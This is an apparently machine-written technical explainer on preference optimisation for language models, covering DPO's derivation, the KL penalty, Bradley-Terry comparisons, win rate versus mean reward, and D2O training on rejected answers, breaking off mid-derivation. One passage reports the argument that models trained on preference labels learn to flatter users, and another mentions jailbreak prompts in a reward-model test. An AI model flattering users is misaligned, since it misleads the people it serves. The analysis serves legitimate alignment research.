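# Modelling human dispreference as a distribution over responses

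## How do models learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers?

Preference optimisation methods train a language model on human judgements of its answers. The data are usually pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a model on such pairs one at a time. Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), a method from 2024, takes only the rejected answers from people and treats them as samples from a distribution of bad answers that the model should move away from. D2O keeps DPO's reference model, reward formula and the shape of its loss function, so it is hard to understand without knowing these parts of DPO.

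### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it, gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has probability $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to 1, so the model is a probability distribution over responses, and the answer a user reads is one sample from it. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the set of adjustable weights.

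A pretrained model only continues text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on the later stages of training, describes the usual steps that follow. Developers first train the model to imitate demonstrations of good responses (supervised fine-tuning). They then tune it on pairs of answers labelled to show which is preferred, and after that they apply reinforcement learning to tasks whose outcome a program can check. Preference tuning therefore starts from a model that already answers questions. Developers keep a frozen copy of this starting point, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure how far the policy (the model being tuned) moves from it.

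The usual measure is the *KL divergence*. It is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose only two responses exist, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the reference model gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. It would be zero if the two models were identical. Swapping the policy and the reference model gives 0.22, so the divergence depends on which model's probabilities are used to weight the average.

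### From choices to rewards

A *reward* $r(x, y)$ is a number for how good $y$ is as a response to $x$. Nobody observes it. What people supply is choices, which are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the choices to the hidden number:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

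The left side is the chance that $y_1$ beats $y_2$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For example, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88 and $\sigma(-2)$ is about 0.12. A response with reward 3 therefore beats a response with reward 1 in about 88% of comparisons. The same is true for rewards of 103 and 101, because only the difference between the rewards matters.

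This is a fairly strong assumption about people. It puts all responses on a single scale, so it cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* and give every pair of responses its own win probability. They prove that, for a close relative of DPO, the choice of which responses to compare can change how the trained policy ranks them, even when the preferences contain no cycle. This does not happen under Bradley-Terry preferences.

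### The objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback

Before DPO, the standard way to use preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers sample two responses per prompt from the fine-tuned model and ask people to choose. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the *dispreferred* one, the one that people rejected. The developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a network that outputs a single score, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l))$ over the pairs. Then they train the policy on

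$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text close to what it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Sampling text is a discrete step that gradients cannot pass through, so developers need a reinforcement learning algorithm and have to keep generating responses from the policy throughout training. This takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

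The objective does have an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

To see why, we write the KL divergence as an average log-ratio, so that the whole objective becomes one average over the policy's responses. Dividing by $-\beta$ and moving the reward inside the logarithm leaves us to minimise the average of $\log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)}$. The denominator does not sum to 1, so we divide it by its total, $Z(x)$, to get $\pi_r$. This adds only a constant, and the expression becomes the KL divergence from the policy to $\pi_r$, minus $\log Z(x)$. The KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are the same.

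The best policy, then, is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. If two responses each have probability 0.5 under the reference model and their rewards are 1 and 0, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. At $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the first a probability of more than 0.9999.

### How DPO turns the solution round

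Nobody can compute $\pi_r$ this way for a real model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues instead took logarithms and solved for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The part that survives is the *implicit reward*:

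$$\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The implicit reward is positive for a response that the policy makes more likely than the reference model does, and negative for one it makes less likely. Using this reward removes the need for a separate reward network and doesn't narrow the range of rewards that training can express. As long as the reference model gives every response some probability, for each reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward matches it, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt.

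The *reward margin* $m$ of a pair is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. DPO puts it where the reward model's difference stood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l)$$

Training becomes ordinary classification on a fixed set of pairs, with no sampling along the way. The gradient shows what an update does:

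$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_w)\big)\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

An optimiser steps against the gradient, so the final bracket pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred response down. The sigmoid in front of the bracket is a weight equal to $\sigma(-m)$. It starts at 0.5, when the policy and reference model are the same, then rises towards 1 if the policy favours the wrong response more strongly and falls towards 0 if it favours the right one. Pairs that the policy still gets wrong therefore have the most influence on the update. The weight seems to be essential. When Rafailov and colleagues tried raising one log-probability and lowering the other without it, the model responded to summarisation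 prompts with long runs of the word "when".

With the weight in place, DPO did well in their tests, which used models of at most 6 billion parameters. Its summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 57% for the standard reinforcement learning algorithm at its best setting. DPO is now often one stage of a longer pipeline. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, for example, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) apply it after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning.

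### One pair in numbers

In this example, $\beta = 0.5$, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation (their default elsewhere was 0.1). The reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.010 and the dispreferred one 0.020. Real responses of a few hundred tokens have far smaller probabilities, but the loss depends only on their ratios.

Suppose that, after updates for other pairs, the policy assigns a probability of 0.008 to the preferred response and 0.040 to the dispreferred one. The implicit rewards are 0.5 × ln(0.008/0.010) = −0.11 and 0.5 × ln(0.040/0.020) = 0.35. The reward margin is −0.46, so the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. The loss is −ln σ(−0.46), about 0.95, and the weight is 0.61. The update from this pair raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one. The table compares this state with three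 others.

| State of the policy | Preferred | Dispreferred | Reward margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference model | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Pair in the wrong order | 0.008 | 0.040 | −0.46 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Preferred doubled, dispreferred halved | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Both lower | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

The "both lower" state has the smallest loss of the four, although the policy there is half as likely as the reference model to give the preferred response. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains that the DPO loss depends on the difference between the two scores, so the margin can grow while both probabilities fall, provided the dispreferred one falls faster. The probability removed from the pair goes to other responses, whose quality the loss does not measure.

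The margin can be positive even when the policy is more likely to give the dispreferred response. When the preferred response has probability 0.012 and the dispreferred one 0.018, for example, the margin is already about 0.14. DPO scores how the policy has changed from the reference model, so a policy that starts with a strong leaning towards bad answers can improve considerably and still be more likely to give them.

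In practice, training on preference pairs can make preferred responses less likely, an effect known as likelihood displacement. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) first took one training step on a single pair. As expected, the preferred response became more likely, the dispreferred one became less likely, and unrelated responses hardly changed. A response close in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. When they took a step on many pairs together, many of the preferred responses became less likely. They suggest this is partly because responses overlap in meaning, so an update for one pair also changes the probabilities of responses in other pairs.

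### What a single label acts on

DPO is an *instance-level* method, which means that each label applies to two particular texts. The loss for one pair depends only on four numbers, the probabilities of $y_w$ and $y_l$ under the policy and under the reference model. Kim and colleagues prove that, in a single step, a response gains probability if it wins more of its comparisons in the data than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and loses probability if it wins fewer. A response that appears in no pair gets no update of its own. The rule does not cover spillover between similar texts, which can help or hurt.

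They also show that two policies can both minimise the DPO loss and still differ arbitrarily on responses that are not in the data. The RLHF objective differs because it averages over responses the policy itself produces. This difference matters a lot for harmful answers. Labelling one set of instructions for making a weapon as rejected lowers the probability of that text, but any effect on the many other ways of writing the same instructions depends on how the model generalises.

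The labels can be based on the sizes of the models that wrote the responses, rather than on a person's comparison of the two texts. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO data for the open model Olmo 3 include 125,000 pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the dispreferred one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's own report, defends this practice by arguing that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. That is plausible on average, but DPO trains on individual pairs, and the label is wrong in any pair where the smaller model wrote the better answer.

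A wrong label swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$ in the gradient, which flips the sign of the bracket, so the update makes the better response less likely and the worse one more likely. The weight on a wrong label also grows as the policy learns the correct preference. Once the policy has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the dispreferred one, a correct label has a weight of 0.33 and a wrong one 0.67, because the loss is the same for a wrong label on a well-learned pair as for a bad mistake by the policy. Softer labels reduce the damage. For *Ministral 3* (2026), a family of small models, the developers replaced the hard verdict with a reward model's estimate of the probability $p$ that one response beats the other. Apart from an added rescaling of $\beta$, the factor in front of the bracket then becomes $p - \sigma(m)$, so a pair that the reward model rates as a toss-up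 causes no update if the policy is also undecided. A confident mistake by the reward model, with $p$ near 0 for the better response, still reverses that pair's update almost in full.

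## What does it mean to prefer one distribution of answers to another?

Each label in a preference dataset compares two particular texts, but a developer usually wants to know which of two models answers better overall. Answering that from the labels requires a rule for comparing distributions of answers. Researchers use either the average win rate or the difference in mean reward. These often agree, but they differ in how they treat rare, very bad answers, which training on rejected data is supposed to remove.

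### Two definitions

Let $\pi$ and $\mu$ be two distributions over responses to a prompt. In D2O, $\pi$ is the policy and $\mu$ is the *dispreferred distribution*, from which the rejected answers are assumed to come.

To get the *average win rate*, draw one response from each distribution, take the chance that a person prefers the one from $\pi$, and average over all possible draws:

$$P_{\text{win}}(\pi \succ \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

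Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, call this the total preference for one policy over another. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same definition and count $\pi$ as the winner if the average is at least one half. The definition doesn't require rewards, because the chance $P(y \succ y')$ can come either from the Bradley-Terry model or from a network that takes both texts as input and predicts the choice directly.

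The *mean-reward comparison* scores each distribution separately. The *distributional reward* of $\pi$ is the average reward of its responses, and the sigmoid turns the difference between two such averages into a probability:

$$P_{\text{mean}}(\pi \succ \mu) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}[r(y')]\big)$$

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, the paper that introduced D2O, use this version.

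If preferences between single answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the two formulas differ only in the order of two steps. The average win rate applies the sigmoid to the difference in reward for each pair of answers and then averages the results, while the mean-reward comparison averages the rewards first and applies the sigmoid once. When all the rewards are close together, the order hardly matters, because the sigmoid is nearly a straight line around zero. When the rewards are far apart, the order matters a great deal, because the sigmoid is almost flat far from zero.

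### An example on which they disagree

Suppose every response from $\mu$ has reward 0. A response from $\pi$ has reward 1 with probability 0.9 and reward −10 with probability 0.1.

The average win rate of $\pi$ is 0.9 × σ(1) + 0.1 × σ(−10), or about 0.66. Its mean reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, and σ(−0.1) is about 0.475. So $\pi$ is clearly better by average win rate and slightly worse by mean reward. The table varies only the reward of the bad answer.

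| Reward of the bad answer | Mean reward of π | Average win rate | Sigmoid of the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.8 | 0.685 | 0.690 |
| −5 | 0.4 | 0.659 | 0.599 |
| −10 | −0.1 | 0.658 | 0.475 |
| −50 | −4.1 | 0.658 | 0.016 |

The average win rate stops falling at 0.658. A response can do no worse than lose every comparison, so a response with probability 0.1 can never cost more than 0.1 of the average, however bad it is. Once an answer reliably loses, a rude reply and a working recipe for a nerve agent count the same. Mean reward has no such floor, and the verdict flips when the bad answer's reward drops below −9. (In the top row the mean-reward figure is the larger of the two, and in the others it is the smaller, which matters for an inequality that Duan and colleagues claim between them.)

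Mean reward can reflect rare catastrophic answers that barely affect the average win rate, which seems a good reason to prefer it where harm is the concern. If one answer in 10,000 is catastrophic, it can change the average win rate by at most 0.0001, while a reward of −10,000 for that answer would lower the mean by one point. Mean reward is also sensitive to rare excellent answers. If the signs in the example are reversed, $\pi$ is usually a little worse than $\mu$ but brilliant one time in ten. Its mean reward is then 0.1, so a comparison of mean rewards favours it with probability 0.525, although it wins only 34% of comparisons between individual answers. Mean reward also doesn't distinguish a model with occasional disasters from one that is always slightly disappointing if their averages match. Stochastic dominance is a stricter test that requires one distribution to be at least as likely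 as the other to reach every level of reward, and neither distribution in this example meets it.

Mean reward is also hard to estimate in practice, because it depends most on the rewards that are hardest to measure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with reward −10 beats one with reward 0 about once in 22,000 comparisons, and a response with reward −12 does so about once in 163,000. No ordinary annotation project could distinguish those two rates, yet moving the bad answer from −10 to −12 triples the deficit in $\pi$'s mean. Comparing the two bad answers directly works much better, since the less bad one should win 88% of the time. Anyone relying on mean reward therefore needs data in which people compare bad answers with worse ones.

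If training could produce any distribution, the disagreement would not matter, because under the Bradley-Terry model a policy that always gives the highest-reward answer is best by both rules. But training rules this out by keeping the policy close to a reference model. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three answers have rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and every allowed policy must give the first answer exactly twice as often as the second. The best mean reward, 0.73, comes from never giving the third answer. Always giving the third answer has a mean of only 0.69 but wins 50 out of 99 comparisons against that policy. The two objectives can therefore select different policies even when the Bradley-Terry model describes people perfectly.

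### Both as cases of one objective

The two definitions are closer relatives than the example suggests. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a general objective for training on preferences:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function of the win probability, and $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$ in RLHF. Setting $\Psi(q) = q$ gives the average win rate. The resulting method is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), the close relative of DPO that Chen and colleagues analysed.

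Setting $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the log-odds, undoes the sigmoid. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds that $y$ beats $y'$ are $r(y) - r(y')$, and their average is the mean reward of $\pi$ minus that of $\mu$. The mean reward of $\mu$ does not depend on the policy, so maximising this difference is the same as maximising the mean reward of $\pi$, which is the RLHF objective. D2O adds a sigmoid, which it applies to the difference.

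Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues object to maximizing log-odds because raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the log-odds as much as raising one from 0.50 to 0.91. Also, if one answer always beats another, the log-odds are infinite and the best policy gives the losing answer zero probability, no matter how strong the KL penalty is. This is quite likely in small datasets. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time and the dataset contains three comparisons, there is a 51% chance that it wins all three. IPO avoids the problem because it uses the win probability itself, which can't exceed 1.

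But that same ceiling and floor are why the average win rate levels off in the table. Limiting the influence of any one answer protects training from overconfident labels, but it also limits the penalty for disastrous answers. I don't see a way to get that protection without weakening the penalty at least somewhat.

### Opponents and cycles

Mean reward gives each distribution a number, so it ranks all distributions in a single order. The average win rate is defined only for a pair, so comparisons among three or more distributions can form a cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example based on a well-known set of dice. One policy produces the outcomes 2, 4 and 9 with equal probability, another 1, 6 and 8, and a third 3, 5 and 7. The higher number always wins. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of nine pairings. All three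 have a mean of 5, so they tie on mean reward.

The individual outcomes here are ranked consistently. The cycle comes from averaging over draws, and it would persist under the Bradley-Terry model if each step on the scale were worth, for example, 10 points of reward. Munos and colleagues respond by changing the goal to finding a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which two policies compete for people's choices. One always exists, though it may have to mix several answers.

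Training against one fixed opponent is simpler, but the result can depend on the opponent. Suppose answer A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. Against an even mixture of all three, A has an average win rate of 0.51 and B has 0.66, so B ranks higher even though A beats it head to head. Chen and colleagues prove that for every fixed opponent distribution, there are some preferences for which IPO doesn't give the highest probability to the answer that beats all others. D2O's opponent is a collection of rejected answers. This choice looks harmless because people are assumed to follow the Bradley-Terry model, which keeps the ranking the same for every opponent.

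### Generation with distributional control

D2O's idea of a reward for a whole distribution comes from work on controlling text generation. Some requirements apply to each text separately, such as being about sport. Others apply only to a collection, such as half of the texts mentioning women. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) handles both with a method called generation with distributional control (GDC).

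The developer defines a feature $\phi(y)$ that is 1 if a text mentions a woman and 0 otherwise. The average of $\phi$ over the model's outputs is then the share of texts that mention women, and the developer sets a target for it, such as 0.5. (A target of 1 turns it into a requirement on every text.) Many distributions meet the target, and GDC picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. With one or more features $\phi_i$, it has the form

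$$p(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\big(\sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(y)\big)}{Z}$$

This is the solution of the RLHF objective with $\sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i$ in place of $r/\beta$. In RLHF the developer chooses $\beta$, and the average follows from that choice. GDC lets the developer choose the average directly, then finds the weights $\lambda_i$ that produce it by sampling from the original model and reweighting the samples until their averages match the chosen values.

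Khalifa and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that had been trained to write Wikipedia biographies. 7.4% of its biographies were about women, or odds of about 0.08 to 1. Reaching 50% means making each biography of a woman about 12.5 times as likely relative to each biography of a man, which corresponds to $\lambda \approx 2.5$. Biographies within each group keep their relative probabilities.

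The formula can only score texts, so a second stage trains a model to generate them with probabilities close to $p$. It samples texts from an approximation of the target, weights each one by how far its probability under the approximation falls below the target, and raises its probability in the model accordingly. The trained model only partly met the targets. The share of women rose to about 36%. In another test, with four targets at once, science biographies rose from 1.5% to about 20% against a target of 40%, and sports biographies fell from 19.5% to 11.9% against a target of 10%.

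Duan and colleagues kept the average and changed the feature. In D2O, the quantity to average is human preference itself. They replaced the fixed target with the requirement that the average for $\pi$ should be higher than the average for $\mu$, and then turned this into a gap to maximise. The reward comes from the same rearrangement as in DPO, so up to a constant the distributional reward is an average of implicit rewards:

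$$r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. Finally, they put $r(\pi)$ and $r(\mu)$ into the Bradley-Terry formula where the rewards of two single answers used to stand. The analogy with GDC is looser than it may appear. A classifier can check whether a biography is about a woman, and a developer can count the results. Nobody can count rewards.

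### What annotators actually judge

The last step in that derivation is an assumption, because no annotator compared $\pi$ with $\mu$. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, warn that real choices may violate the Bradley-Terry model even for pairs of single answers. For distributions, there are no choices to check the model against.

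The model for single answers also does not imply the model for distributions. Suppose annotators follow Bradley-Terry exactly, and a developer repeatedly shows them one random answer from the $\pi$ of the first example and one from $\mu$. They will choose the answer from $\pi$ 66% of the time. The 47.5% figure would have to come from a different experiment, perhaps one in which a judge reads a hundred answers from each model and picks the better model. Even then, it is far from obvious that the judge would average over the answers. Many people would reject a model outright for one set of weapon instructions, and others would forgive a few bad answers.

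The assumption is easier to defend as a choice of goal. RLHF already maximises expected reward, and anyone who accepts that aim should also accept that the distribution with the higher mean reward is better. The sigmoid around the difference never changes which distribution ranks higher, only the strength of the training signal. On this reading, the 47.5% does not predict anybody's vote, so votes cannot confirm or refute it.

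The average win rate has the advantage here because a developer can estimate it by sampling pairs of responses and asking people which they prefer. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses it to measure how often the top-scoring response out of several samples beats an ordinary response, and notes that the estimate doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that, under two consistency conditions, some form of win rate is the only evaluation that fits pairwise preference data. This is a strong argument about what comparisons can measure, but it leaves open whether comparisons are enough for a developer worried about rare disasters.

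### Distributions over people and over rewards

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) has a similar name but studies how the value of a single response varies with hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects the value but that the reward model can't see, such as who is judging the response. The distribution is over people, or over the reward values that different people would assign to that response. D2O's distributions are over responses, and each response has one reward.

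Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grants makes a response 1 point worse for 80% of users and 10 points better for the other 20%. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, but 80% of users would vote against the mention. The paper proves that standard preference learning follows the votes rather than the average. If annotators compare randomly chosen pairs, it ranks each response by its *Borda count*, the average chance that people prefer it to the alternatives.

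So the conflict between counting wins and averaging values appears again, with people in place of responses. Munos and colleagues show how close the two problems are by reusing the nine numbers from the dice as the scores that three people give to three responses. One response gets 2, 4 and 9 from the three people in turn, another gets 1, 6 and 8, and the last gets 3, 5 and 7. Each person has a consistent ranking, yet the majority preferences form a cycle in which each response beats the next by two votes to one. The margin differs from the earlier five in nine because the same person now scores both responses, whereas two policies draw their responses independently.

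*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds a response's expected win rate among users with linear expressions in the average utilities, so the gap between votes and values is limited. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when context is hidden, no algorithm can always recover the order of the average utilities from comparisons alone. This affects D2O indirectly, because a reward learned from many people's choices may already underweight a minority with a lot at stake, and averaging that reward over responses does not correct this.

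Their own remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response. They tested it on a dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the data given to the model did not show which was which. The test measured how often the reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model did so for 25% of the prompts. The best version of the new model did so for 13% when it scored each response by the lowest 1% of its range, though its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Without this pessimistic rule, the same model did so for 32%. The improvement came from giving extra weight to low scores, which a plain average of rewards, like the one in D2O, does not do.

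## Can a model be trained on rejected answers alone?

If many approved answers are bad, a developer might do better to train only on the rejected ones. Duan and colleagues propose this for safety training. They argue that people identify harmful answers more reliably than good ones, and that current models can already give helpful answers. The evidence for the first claim is mixed. Another problem, a technical one, is that lowering the probability of a bad answer makes other answers more likely, and a loss built only on rejected answers does not directly control which ones.

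### How clean are the labels?

Duan and colleagues examined two datasets of human judgements, HH and PKU-SafeRLHF. HH contains comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators compared answers and also marked each one as safe or unsafe.

In PKU-SafeRLHF, both answers are unsafe in 47.08% of the pairs, exactly one is unsafe in 37.24%, and both are safe in 15.68%. So in almost half of the pairs, even the preferred answer is unsafe, and DPO would train the model to give it more often. In the pairs used to train Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, both answers are unsafe in 35%, exactly one is unsafe in 18%, and both are safe in 47%.

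Automatic judges often disagreed with the human choices. GPT-4 picked the human-preferred answer in 34% of HH pairs and 48% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, though some of the remaining pairs may have been ties. A reward model scored the preferred answer higher in only 55% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Where they disagree, either the human or the automatic judge could be wrong.

A toxicity classifier flagged 33.88% of the preferred answers in one dataset and 8.03% in the other. A table in the paper's appendix lists the higher figure for HH, but a later passage lists it for PKU-SafeRLHF. The later passage fits the paper's other numbers better. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where half the answers are preferred ones, the classifier flagged 40.71% of all answers. If it flagged only 8% of the preferred half, it must have flagged 73% of the rejected half. That seems unlikely, because it flagged only 46.65% of the answers that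 annotators had marked as unsafe.

That last figure is also the paper's main evidence that the negative examples are sound, but it is weak evidence. The gap between 46.65% and 40.71% is small, partly because unsafe answers make up about two thirds of the whole dataset. The shares of each type of pair imply that the classifier flagged roughly 29% of the answers marked as safe, so the human labels do carry information. But the classifier found nothing wrong with more than half of the answers marked as unsafe, so either it misses a lot of harm or many of the labels are wrong. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study noise in the negative examples.

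The comparison also mixes two kinds of label. D2O's negative examples are answers that annotators marked as unsafe in their own right, while the positive examples in the analysis only had to be better than the answer they were paired with. About a third of the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF are marked "safe", and using these as the positive examples would remove the pairs in which one unsafe answer beats another. Much of the case against approved answers is therefore an objection to relative judgements.

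### Are people better at rejecting than approving?

Duan and colleagues argue that rejections should be more reliable because of negativity bias, the tendency of bad things to affect people more strongly than good ones, citing a 2001 paper by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman. But sensitivity to harm doesn't guarantee accuracy in judging it, since an annotator who is quick to notice danger may also reject harmless answers that sound dangerous.

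Their other argument, that bad answers are easier to identify than good ones, is better. One harmful sentence is enough to make an answer a valid negative example, so an annotator can reject a long answer at the first serious fault. The annotator has to check all of it for every kind of harm before approving it.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper without new experiments, takes this argument much further. Cheng claims that "which answer is better?" has no stable answer, because it depends on who is asking and how they weigh accuracy, tone, detail and other qualities against each other. In his account, annotators fall back on surface features such as agreement with the user, and models learn to flatter. He argues that "what is wrong with this answer?" is easier, since someone can check for a false statement or a leaked password without weighing up everything else.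 He also reasons that each prohibition only removes possible answers, so with enough prohibitions nearly everything left should be acceptable.

The argument is most convincing for factual errors and broken formats, and less so for safety, where the same chemistry explanation can be fine for a student and dangerous for someone else. The step from rules to examples is also too quick. "Do not write malware" rules out every piece of malware, but a dataset of rejected answers contains particular programs, and the model has to generalise from them. Cheng accepts that this approach may not work for helpfulness, creativity and tone, and would use positive preferences for those.

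Label noise also doesn't clearly justify dropping the approved answers. When an annotator picks the wrong answer, the better one is labelled as rejected, and discarding the "preferred" answer still leaves the model training to unlearn a good one. Marking each answer separately avoids this kind of error, though annotators can still mark an answer wrongly.

Random mistakes can also cancel out. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite work that puts the noise in HH at more than 25% of labels. They then study DPO and related losses in a simplified setting, where each answer is one token and the prompts form two clusters in the model's internal representation, with opposite preferred answers. If annotators swap a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels at random, the trained model still ranks nearly all new pairs correctly as long as

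$$\epsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples and $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. Training can tolerate error rates approaching one half if the clusters are tight and there is enough data, but it needs far more data when they are loose. If $\gamma$ falls from 2 to 0.2, the factor in front of the square root rises from 2 to 11, and keeping the same tolerance takes about 30 times as many examples, ignoring the logarithm.

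PKU-SafeRLHF probably belongs at the difficult end, because its preferred answers score only 0.27 higher on average than the rejected ones, with a variance of 2.27. Real errors are also partly systematic. If annotators tend to favour detailed answers even when the detail is harmful, collecting more data will repeat the mistake.

DPO learns poorly from close pairs even when the label is right, but their preferred answers can still be useful. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by language models, and split them into three groups by the difference in their scores. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. The smaller the difference, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. They then ran DPO on the clear pairs, followed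 by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the 7,387 closest pairs. This worked better than continuing with DPO on the closest pairs or leaving them out.

That is a reason not to discard approved answers by default. It is weaker evidence for safety data, because two answers with nearly equal scores in UltraFeedback may both be good, while a close pair in PKU-SafeRLHF often consists of two harmful answers. Imitating the slightly less harmful one would still teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

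### The loss without a preferred answer

Suppose a developer drops the approved answers anyway. DPO minimises $-\log \sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Without the preferred answer, only the second part remains:

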